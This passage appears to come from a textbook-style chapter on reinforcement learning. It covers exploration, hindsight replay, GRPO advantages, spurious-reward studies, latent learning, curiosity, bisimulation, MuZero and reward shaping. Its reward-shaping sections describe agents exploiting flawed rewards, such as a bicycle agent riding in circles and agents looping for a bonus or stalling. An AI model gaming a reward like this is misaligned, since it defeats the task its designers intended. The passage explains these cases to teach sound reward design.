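The best-known real example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb several ladders and jump over a moving skull to reach a key that gives the first points. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind tested the deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on 49 Atari games. It reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them, but scored 0 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the same as random play.

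To address this problem, a team at OpenAI added an intrinsic reward for unfamiliar screens in 2018. Its agent averaged about 8,000 points, more than an average human player scores. Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps an archive of the places it has reached and returns to them before exploring further. It averaged more than 43,000 points. Both methods work because new screens in this game tend to lie on the way to more points. Neither would help much with the lock, where every untried sequence of choices is equally new.

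### Learning from failed attempts

Hindsight experience replay, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, lets agents that receive a goal as part of their input learn from failures. Suppose a robot arm tries to push a puck to point A, but the puck stops at point B. The program stores the attempt as a failure to reach A. It also stores a copy in which the goal is B, so the attempt counts as a success. Q-learning can use the altered copy because its update doesn't depend on why the agent chose an action. After many failures, the agent has learned to push the puck to many different places, eventually including A.

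One of the tests used a row of bits. Each action flipped one bit, and the reward was −1 at every step until the row matched a target pattern. An ordinary deep Q-network learned the task for rows of up to 13 bits. With hindsight replay, it learned the task for 50 bits, even though a row that long has about 10¹⁵ possible patterns, so the agent would almost never reach the target by chance.

The method requires the agent to know which state counts as success. In the bit task, it can see the target and only has to learn how to reach it. With the lock, it could learn in hindsight to enter any combination on request, but that wouldn't help it find out which one opens the lock.

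### Eight answers with the same score

Language models run into the same difficulty when they train on mathematics problems. A program typically checks the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, a set-up known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A popular algorithm for it is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy gradient method that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's multiplier, or advantage, depends on how its reward compares with the others:

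Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The group average takes the place of a learned critic. For a group of eight answers, the formula gives these advantages:

| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
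| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

If one answer in eight is correct, the update makes that answer much more likely and the other seven slightly less likely. If all eight have the same score, the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations then set the advantage to 0. The model therefore learns as little from eight correct answers as from eight wrong ones.

A single correct answer gets the largest multiplier, but the update is strongest when the group splits evenly between correct and wrong answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the update for a question equals the standard deviation in the last column times the contrast between the correct and the wrong answers. That standard deviation is highest at an even split.

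A model rarely earns a reward on hard questions. If it solves a question 1% of the time and writes answers in groups of eight, all eight will be wrong in 92% of groups. According to *POPE* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct found a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems in one widely used training set, even with 32 tries at each.

One response is to throw these groups away. *DAPO* (2025), from a team at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes a training system that keeps sampling questions until it has a full batch in which every group contains both correct and wrong answers. Without this filter, fewer questions in each batch would contribute to the updates as the model learned to answer more of them correctly every time, and the updates would become noisier. The team added the filter last, after several other changes to GRPO, and the score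 of its 32-billion-parameter model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 42% to 50%. That was the largest gain from any single change, though the size of each gain may depend on the order in which the team made the changes.

Filtering requires extra sampling, and the model still learns nothing from the discarded questions. Reusing questions that recently gave mixed results within a group requires less. *Prompt replay* (2026) found that this greatly reduced the number of wasted groups and sped up early learning, but accuracy then levelled off and the ordinary method caught up.

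Other researchers try to recover a signal from the groups themselves. When every answer is correct, the model has good answers to reinforce but no worse ones to compare them with. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates the effect of adding artificial answers with a reward of 0. Adding one to a group of eight correct answers gives each correct answer an advantage of about +0.33. Adding more raises the advantage further, but the paper warns that a larger advantage doesn't lead to better performance. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) instead adjusts the randomness of the model's answers to a question based on past results on that question, so that questions that had stopped giving a signal may produce mixed scores again. It reports better average accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks.

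When every answer is wrong, there is nothing to reinforce, and the model usually needs outside information. *POPE* supplies the opening of a known solution. Even a short opening can make a correct answer much more likely, and the model then learns from its own attempts to finish the solution. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints that suit the first model's current ability. Adding easier problems is not a reliable alternative, because *POPE* found that training on a mix of easy and hard problems speeds up progress on the easy ones but often stalls it on the hard ones.

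A reward for partial progress can help if someone knows the right answer and success requires several steps. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* trains models on tasks such as guessing games, where they must ask a series of questions. After each turn, the model receives a reward for any increase in the probability it assigns to the correct solution. Models trained this way did better than models rewarded only for the final outcome.

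### Rewards at random

All this suggests that a model needs rewards that depend on the quality of its answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported an apparent exception. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, using GRPO with several different rewards, some of which had little or nothing to do with being right. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition questions. Its accuracy rose under every reward:

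| The model gets a reward of 1 for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of its own earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decides) | 21.4 |
| Putting its answer in a box | 13.8 |

The same study included a control in which the reward was always 0, and the model didn't change at all. A random reward does change the model's weights, because coin tosses give the answers in a group different scores, so the advantages are not 0. But the advantages average out to 0, and if most of the rewarded answers are correct, so are most of the penalised ones. This leaves open why the random changes led to higher accuracy.

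Shao and colleagues also ran the same experiment on four versions of Meta's Llama 3 and two of OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. With random or wrong rewards, these models usually improved very little or got worse. Even for Qwen, the benefit nearly disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the model's training data was collected. Rewards that didn't use correct answers changed its score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and true rewards were clearly better.

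Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. These solutions were correct much more often than the others. Under random rewards, the share with code rose as high as 95.6%. Making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. This suggests that the random rewards strengthened a tendency Qwen already had, which happened to be useful.

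The original explanation for why random rewards would strengthen a model's habits is clipping, GRPO's limit on how much one round of updates can change each token's probability, typically 20% of its old value. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. Rare tokens hit the limit more easily, so random updates may favour what the model already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, they no longer saw a reliable improvement, although some runs still improved by chance.

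Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result. In their runs, Qwen often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They calculated that the part of the update due to clipping was at most 1/17 the size of the rest. That comparison isn't decisive, because the larger part averages out to 0 under random rewards while the effect of clipping can accumulate. They also found improvements in a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger reasoning model, so the improvement isn't unique to Qwen.

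They propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, the expected damage is n(G − n)/G, which is 4 when 8 of 16 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But correct rewards would have given a total signal of the same size, so on average random rewards destroy all of it. The formula can explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why their accuracy goes up.

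Another possible explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems in its training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. They also found that Qwen scored far lower when the questions used its official chat template, and that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only restored the performance it had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the same model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

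Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorisation inside the network. As Qwen trained with wrong rewards, the answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to it, but the full texts became less predictable. Llama and OLMo did not show this pattern. The researchers could raise or lower Qwen's score on problems it had probably seen by changing the activity of certain neurons in its middle layers. However, they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion.

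Memorisation can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, however. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and saved versions of OLMo2-7B from different points in its original training. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. Versions from the final phase of training, which used selected, higher-quality text, sometimes improved greatly with random rewards as well.

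In one experiment, they took a version from just before this final phase and one from shortly after it began, and trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, the earlier version gained 0.6 percentage points on average over 16 runs, and the later version gained 4.5. The later version's best run went from 13.5% to 80%, but the averages are the better guide, because identifying the best run requires checking its answers, which brings back the information that the random rewards left out. Since both versions trained on the same answers and rewards, the difference between them must come from what each had already learned.

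*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, leaves the question open because the studies use different models, prompts and clipping. Contamination probably explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, while Mao and colleagues' results suggest that a model can have abilities it doesn't yet use reliably. In either case, the useful information came from earlier training. Random updates push an untrained agent in the corridor in no particular direction, but a pretrained model already has strong habits, and random updates may happen to strengthen a good one.

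### Removing the reward after learning

The agent in the zero-reward corridor had never received a reward. Removing rewards from a trained agent has a different effect, which depends on whether training continues.

Suppose the agent has learned the correct values of 9 for cell 3 and 10 for cell 4. All the rewards then disappear, but the agent keeps walking from cell 3 to cell 5 and updating its values by TD learning with a learning rate of 0.5.

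| Episodes without reward | V(3) | V(4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.81 | 0.63 |

The values fall by the same amounts as they rose during the first four rewarded episodes, and cell 3 again lags one episode behind cell 4. Psychologists call the corresponding process in animals extinction, in which a rat that has learned to press a lever for food, for example, gradually stops once the food no longer comes. In the table, the new values replace the old ones, but Ivan Pavlov found that an extinguished response in dogs partly returned after a rest, which suggests that the original learning had survived.

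Behaviour can change less smoothly than the values. The Q-learning agent from the previous section turns back at cell 4 after a single unrewarded visit to cell 5. If it always chooses the highest-valued move and starts its second unrewarded episode in cell 3, it moves back and forth among cells 2, 3 and 4 for 35 steps before re-entering cell 5, because the outdated values take that long to decline.

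Not every learning algorithm produces extinction. In REINFORCE without a baseline, a return of 0 means an update of 0, so the agent would keep going right even with learning switched on. An actor-critic agent would change, because its critic still predicts 10 and the first unrewarded step into cell 5 produces an error of −10. With GRPO, if a grader suddenly gave every answer 0, all the advantages would be zero and the model would keep what it had learned. The exception is a version with a KL penalty, which DAPO omits. This extra term discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started from. As *RewardFlow* (2026) points out, only this term remains when every attempt fails, and it would gradually undo the training.

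If learning is off, removing the reward does not change a stored policy, so the corridor agent keeps walking to cell 5. A language model whose developer fixes its weights before release also keeps solving mathematics problems the way its training rewarded, even though nobody scores the answers any more.

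## What can an agent learn without a reward?

In a corridor without rewards, every value settles at 0, but an agent can still learn where each move leads by exploring. It has no use for this knowledge until a reward appears. Psychologists call this latent learning, and the classic evidence for it comes from rats.

### Hungry rats in a maze

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik of the University of California published an experiment in which three groups of hungry rats ran through a maze every day. The first group always found food at the end, and the second never did. The third found none for the first ten days and then found food every day after that. A textbook graph of the results, Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, covers 17 days.

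The researchers counted wrong turns. By day 7, according to UCF's *Psych in Real Life*, both unfed groups were making about 20 per run, and the fed group was making fewer. On day 11, the third group did no better than the second because the rats couldn't know about the food until they reached it. On day 12, after a single meal, the third group made about as few errors as the rats that had eaten there every day. Ormrod (2008) notes in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* that they even did better than that group. The rats that never found food still made more than 15 errors per run on days 13 to 15.

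The simple TD rule could not produce this result because it passes value back by only one state per episode. In a maze with 14 junctions in a row, like those Tolman used, the estimate for the first junction would not change until the fourteenth rewarded run. The rats had apparently learned much of the layout before they had any reason to use it. Tolman concluded that reinforcement mainly affects whether an animal shows what it has learned.

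This conclusion is less secure than it may look, because food may not have been the only reward in the maze. *Tell me why* notes that getting out was itself a small reward, and even the rats that never found food improved a little. A weak reward might have taught them the route without giving them much reason to take it. Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* and lists among their errors the claim that these experiments prove unequivocally that learning doesn't require reinforcement.

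There is also less support for Tolman's idea that rats form a "cognitive map" from which they can work out new routes. In a 1946 experiment, rats learned an indirect route to food. When the researchers blocked that route and opened 18 other alleys, the rats most often chose one that led roughly towards the food. But a lamp behind the food had been the only light in the room, so the rats could have been heading for the lamp. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of this type of experiment, found that the result replicates poorly, and found little evidence that rats take shortcuts.

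### Learning where moves lead

The most direct machine counterpart of latent learning is a learned transition model. The agent counts how often each action in each state led to each next state:

p̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

This formula doesn't include reward. In the corridor, if an agent knows that its moves never fail, it needs to try each of the six only once. If someone then tells it the rewards, it can work out the values by value iteration and go straight to cell 5. This resembles what the rats did on day 12.

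The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, stores long-run predictions instead of single steps. For each state s, it holds the number of times the agent can expect to enter each state s′ from then on, with later visits discounted:

M(s, s′) = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(S_{t+1} = s′) | S₀ = s ]

The term 1(…) equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The value of a state is then the sum of expected visits times rewards:

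v_π(s) = Σ_s′ M(s, s′) · R(s′)

The agent can learn M by TD learning, with each visit to s′ counting as a reward of 1. In the corridor, an agent that moves at random with γ = 0.9 learns these numbers:

| Starting cell | Expected visits to cell 1 | Expected visits to cell 5 | Value if cell 1 pays 2 | Value if cell 1 pays 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 3.04 | 15.1 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 4.54 | 11.3 |
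| 4 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 7.04 | 10.1 |

Cell 5 gives a reward of 10 in both cases. The values for a reward of 2 match those from the Bellman equations. When the reward rises to 20, the agent only has to redo the multiplication.

This method's weakness is that M describes a particular policy. Suppose the agent learned M while always walking right, and then the reward of 10 disappears from cell 5. If the agent steps left from cell 3, its old policy takes it from cell 2 straight back to the right, so M contains no visits to cell 1 from cell 2. The agent therefore computes a value of 0 for both moves from cell 3, although there is a reward of 2 in cell 1, two steps away. An agent with a transition model would find that reward by planning.

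Where rats finish exploring a maze affects how fast they later learn to find food in it. In an experiment by Karn and Munn, one group of rats explored a maze without food, and each trial ended at the place where food would later appear. A second group explored for equally long, but the researchers removed the rats from wherever they were. The first group later learned the way to the food fastest, followed by the second group and then by rats that had not explored the maze.

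Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, reproduced this pattern in simulations. Their agents learned a successor representation during 50 trials without a reward, then had 50 trials with a reward of 5 at the goal. Exploration that ended at the future goal helped more than random exploration or exploration that ended in the wrong place. However, ending every trial at the same empty spot distinguishes that spot from others. The simulations also replayed extra transitions from the goal to itself, to imitate the time real rats spent shut in the goal box. These agents could therefore learn something about the goal as well as the layout before the first reward.

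### Preparing for any reward

The accuracy of a transition model depends on how well the agent has explored, and an agent that moves at random may never see most of a large environment. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much exploration an agent needs to prepare for any reward. In the first phase of their setup, the agent plays a number of episodes and observes states but no rewards. In the second, it can no longer act in the environment. It receives a reward function, which an adversary may have designed, and must compute a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible.

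Their algorithm succeeds with high probability, and the same data work for any number of reward functions. When ε is small, the number of episodes it needs is of the order of

H⁵S²A / ε²

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. This leaves out logarithmic factors and assumes that each reward lies between 0 and 1. Jin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can need fewer than about H²S²A/ε² episodes in the worst case. If the agent knows the reward from the start, about H²SA/ε² are enough. Not knowing it therefore multiplies the cost by S, or by 1,000 in an environment with 1,000 states.

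Intuitively, the extra factor arises because an agent that must prepare for any reward has to estimate, for each action, the probability of each of the S possible next states. With a single known reward, the agent needs to estimate only one number for each action, the average value of the next state.

The algorithm makes up its own rewards for the exploration phase. For each state and each step of the episode, it creates a reward function that gives a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. It then uses an ordinary reinforcement learning method to learn policies that obtain this reward. The agent collects data by following policies picked at random from those it has learned. It can ignore states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, because they hardly affect the expected return.

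Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, settled most of the rest of this question. They proved that an agent needs at least about H³S²A/ε² episodes in environments whose transition probabilities can change from one step of an episode to the next. An algorithm from 2021 already matched this bound, apart from logarithmic factors. The number of episodes needed falls to about H³SA/ε² if the agent knows that the reward will come from a fairly small set of candidates. Knowing roughly what the task might be therefore reduces the exploration needed, even if the agent never receives a reward while exploring. All these results assume that the agent can list the states in a table, which is impossible for an agent that sees the world through a camera.

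### Curiosity and the noisy television

For larger environments, researchers often use curiosity, an intrinsic reward for meeting something unexpected. One common version trains a network f to predict what the agent will observe next and pays the agent for the network's error:

r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is the current observation, such as a game screen, and φ converts the next one into a shorter list of numbers. As the agent explores a place, the predictions improve and the reward shrinks, so the agent gets more reward by going somewhere else.

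In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on a curiosity reward alone, without the game score, in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal a lot about the task. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough for it to learn to score well.

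The curious agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games when they used the better of two ways of computing φ. In *Breakout*, breaking bricks creates new patterns, while losing brings back the familiar full wall, so a curious agent has a reason to keep the ball in play. An agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of *Super Mario Bros.* discovered 11 levels. When curious agents played both sides of *Pong*, their rallies became so long that the emulator broke down.

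But beating random play is a low bar, and in some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works in so many games because game designers arrange new things along the way to success. So the agents benefited from the designers' work even though they never saw the score. They also had a reward at every step, computed from their own predictions.

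This kind of reward fails when something in the environment is impossible to predict. The standard thought experiment is a television that shows random images, and Burda and colleagues tried it in a simulated maze with nine rooms. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. With curiosity added, the agent usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning became much slower, although some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably after long training.

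Suppose a television shows either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 no matter how long the agent watches. The error for walking down a hallway falls to 0 once the network has learned what comes next. An agent rewarded for prediction error will therefore eventually get reward only from the television.

One remedy is to estimate how random each outcome is and subtract that estimate from the reward. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), agents with this correction did far better than agents that only predicted pixels when a noisy television was added to *Space Invaders* and *Mario*. Two other popular forms of curiosity did well without the television but remained vulnerable to a television that the agent could control.

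Another is to reward improvement in the predictions, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still describe the noisy television as an open problem and use a new version of this idea:

r = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

If an update reduces the error for a hallway from 0.4 to 0.1, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.4. The error for the television stays at 0.25, so its reward is 0. Individual errors fluctuate, so a second network learns to predict the previous model's typical error. Hou and colleagues report that their agent explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher on noisy Atari games than agents using earlier methods. Their proof that the reward tracks how much the model has learned assumes a simple form of noise.

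### Skills and goals

An agent can also reward itself for behaving in recognisably different ways. In 2018 Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues published an influential method of this kind in *Diversity Is All You Need*, whose subtitle is *Learning Skills without a Reward Function*. At the start of each episode, the program picks a skill number z at random and gives it to the policy. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess z from the states the agent visits. The reward is

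r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill and p(z) is the probability of picking that skill in the first place. With four equally likely skills, the reward is 0 if the discriminator can only guess, and ln(0.9/0.25), or about 1.28, if it is 90% sure of the right one. In the corridor, an agent with two skills might learn to go left with one and right with the other, even if neither end paid anything.

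This formula is a reward function, despite the paper's subtitle, but it contains nothing about a task. Simulated bodies trained with it learned to walk and jump, and in several benchmark environments one of the skills happened to solve the task. Picking out that skill still requires a reward or a person's judgement. Skills can also differ in useless ways, such as standing still in different poses.

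METRA, a 2023 method, encourages skills that take the agent to places many steps apart. Its developers saw this as a departure from the older aim of making skills easy to tell apart. In a 2025 conference paper, Chongyi Zheng and colleagues argued that the older aim largely explains METRA's success. They used that aim and a relative of the successor representation to build a simpler method that performed about as well.

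Contrastive learning lets an agent learn to reach goals from its own past behaviour. The program takes a state and action from its records, together with a state that came later in the same episode and a number of unrelated states. It trains two networks, φ and ψ, so that the score

φ(s, a) · ψ(g)

is higher when g is the state that really came later than when it is one of the others. The score ends up measuring how likely the action is to lead to g, compared with how often g comes up in general. The policy then learns to choose actions with a high score for its goal. As with hindsight experience replay, the agent learns from every episode, including those in which it fails.

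Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave such an agent one difficult goal and had it try for that goal in every episode. In three of the four tasks, a simulated robot arm had to put a lid on a box, a block in a bin or a peg in a hole. In 600,000 episodes of each of these tasks, random actions never succeeded. The agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 trials with the lid, 9,329 with the block and 15,895 with the peg. Before its first success, it learned to move its hand, then to push objects, and then to pick them up. It also did better than a version that practised on a mix of easier and harder goals chosen by people. Liu and colleagues say they lack a clear theoretical explanation for this.

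In 2025 Kevin Wang and colleagues improved the results further by deepening the networks used in contrastive learning from the usual handful of layers to as many as 1,024. Performance on simulated movement and manipulation tasks rose 2- to 50-fold. A simulated humanoid with a 4-layer network threw itself towards the goal, while one with 16 layers walked there upright.

The training data of these agents contains no rewards, but the goal serves the same purpose. Liu and colleagues note that, if the states are discrete, their objective is equivalent to a reward of 1 for being in the goal state and 0 everywhere else. The user has to provide an example of success instead of writing code that recognises it.

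### Which details matter

Learning about everything in an environment is expensive, and much of it may never affect the reward. Bisimulation is a precise criterion for what an agent can ignore. The idea comes from theoretical computer science, and Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig worked it out for Markov decision processes in a 2003 paper. Two states s and t are equivalent if, for every action a,

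R(s, a) = R(t, a)

P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a) for every group C of equivalent states

Equivalent states give the same rewards and lead to equivalent states with the same probabilities. To find the groups of equivalent states, a program can start with all the states in one group and keep splitting any group whose members break one of these rules, until none do.

Suppose a light in the corridor flashes red or green at the start of each episode and then goes out. A full description of the state now includes the cell and the colour, which makes six combinations for the three middle cells. Whether the agent has to remember the colour depends on the rewards:

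| Rewards | Groups among the six states | What the best move depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 1 | Nothing, since all moves are equally good |
| 2 in cell 1, 10 in cell 5 | 3 | Nothing, since right is always best |
| 2 in cell 1, 10 in cell 5 after red, 0 after green | 6 | The colour |

With the original rewards, the agent can forget the colour immediately. With the last set, it should go right after red and left after green, so it has to remember the colour even in cell 3, where neither move gives a reward. The table also shows that an agent may need less information to act than to predict values. With the original rewards, it needs to know its cell to predict the return but not to choose a move.

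By this criterion, a noisy television that affects no reward and nothing else in the environment is irrelevant, so all its images are grouped together. In 2020 Amy Zhang and colleagues trained networks to give similar internal descriptions to nearly equivalent states. Their agents learned to control simulated robots well even with unrelated videos playing in the background. The method's weakness is the opposite of curiosity's. If rewards almost never arrive, nearly all states look equivalent, and training does little to make the network distinguish them.

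Value equivalence applies a similar idea to models of the environment. In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues defined two models as value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if both give the same result in the Bellman equation:

r_π + γP_π v

Here r_π is the expected reward under policy π, P_π contains the transition probabilities under that policy, and v is one of the value functions. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state X, worth 4, or state Y, worth 8. A model in which the action always leads to a third state Z, worth 6, is wrong about what happens but gives the right value. If a new reward makes X worth 10 and the other two worth 0, the action is worth 5 before discounting, but the model gives 0. The more policies and value functions a model has to handle, the fewer models qualify, and only the true model qualifies if it has to handle all of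 them.

MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns the model it uses for search. AlphaZero used the rules of the game to work out the position after each move in its search. MuZero instead converts the current position into an internal state, a list of numbers, and a network predicts how each move will change that list. MuZero predicts the reward, value and policy from each internal state, and it is trained to make these predictions more accurate over several moves ahead. The internal state does not have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board or screen. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it in Go, and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari games.

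Reward and value alone can provide little information when experience is limited. EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced in 2021, added a task to MuZero's training. The model must predict an internal state for the next step that matches the one it computes from the next screen. With this and two other changes, EfficientZero exceeded the average human score across 26 Atari games after only two hours of play in each.

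A model that keeps only what matters for reward may also be hard to reuse. In *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (2023), Jinke He and colleagues found that MuZero's model was inaccurate when used to evaluate policies unlike those it had trained on, even with the reward unchanged. MuZero still plays well because its search favours moves to which its learned policy gives a high probability, and its model is more accurate for those.

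## Which changes to a reward function leave behaviour the same?

Some changes to a reward function don't affect the best policy. In the corridor, a penalty of 3 for each non-final move left the best policy unchanged, but a penalty of 4 did not. Whether a change affects the best policy usually depends on the environment. A few kinds of change preserve the best policy in every environment, and designers can use them to guide an agent without changing its task.

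### Scaling and shifting

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the policies stay in the same order. If the rewards in the corridor were 200 and 1,000 instead of 2 and 10, cells 2, 3 and 4 would have values of 810, 900 and 1,000, and the agent would still go right. Multiplying by 0 makes all policies equally good, and multiplying by a negative number reverses their order.

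This holds only if the agent maximises return alone. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) therefore limits the rule to unregularised Q-learning, which has no extra terms such as a KL penalty. If an agent maximises reward minus a KL penalty with a fixed weight, multiplying the rewards by ten makes the penalty count for a tenth as much relative to reward, and the best policy moves further from the reference model.

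Adding a constant c to the reward for every step is harmless if the task never ends, because every return then rises by c/(1 − γ), or 10c at γ = 0.9. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* states that it is also harmless if all trajectories from each state have the same length, and notes that typical tasks with goal or failure states don't meet this condition. In the corridor, the agent decides how long the episode lasts. Staying in the middle cells forever earns 10c, while finishing from cell 4 earns 10 + c, so the agent stops finishing once c exceeds about 1.11.

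| Added to every move | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −2 | 1.4 | 6 | Left from cell 2, right from cells 3 and 4 |
| 0 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | Always right |
| 1 | 10.81 | 10.9 | 11 | Always right |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Never finish |

A large enough bonus per step therefore rewards stalling, and a large enough penalty makes the agent settle for the nearest exit. The pole-balancing task is even more sensitive. Subtracting 1 from its default reward of +1 per step makes every policy score zero, and subtracting 2 makes it best to drop the pole as fast as possible.

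The shift would leave behaviour the same if the agent kept receiving c forever after the episode ended. A designer can get the same effect by adding c/(1 − γ), rather than c, to the last reward. With c = 2, finishing from cell 4 would then earn 10 + 20 = 30, and staying would still earn 20.

Language models trained with GRPO usually get one reward per answer, so every episode contains the same number of rewards. GRPO's formula also cancels the effect of adding a constant to all the rewards or multiplying them all by a positive number, so scores of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as scores of −3 and 7.

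### A bonus that the agent can collect forever

Suppose a designer wants to draw the agent towards the right-hand side of the corridor and adds a bonus of 2 for each entry into cell 3. From cell 4, the agent can finish for 10. It can also step back into cell 3 for 2, return to cell 4 for nothing, and repeat:

2 + 0.9² · 2 + 0.9⁴ · 2 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 10.5

This is more than 10, so the best policy never finishes. Any bonus above 10 · (1 − 0.81) = 1.9 has this effect. At γ = 0.99 the threshold drops to about 0.2, because delaying the reward of 10 reduces its value less.

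Giving the bonus only once stops the agent from looping, but an agent that starts in cell 4 would still go back to collect it, since 2 + 0.81 · 10 = 10.1. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes this point about milestone bonuses in general. A one-time bonus can't accumulate, but it can still change which route is best.

The best-known example of this problem is an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained to balance a simulated bicycle and drive it to a goal, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). According to their account, quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they at first paid the agent for any progress towards the goal, with no penalty for heading the other way. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned rewards while approaching the goal and lost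 nothing while moving away.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, reproduced this failure on purpose. Their agents had to cross a small grid to a goal, and some received a bonus for every move that brought them closer, with no penalty for moving away. None of the 20 agents with this bonus learned the task. When they always took their preferred action, they ended up in a loop in almost every test episode. Similar loops have appeared in systems whose designers did not expect them.

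### Potential-based shaping

The bicycle's circles helped to motivate a theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. Their remedy is to charge the agent for leaving a good state as well as paying it for arriving. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this to the reward for each transition:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of N steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

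[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})]

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains is

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

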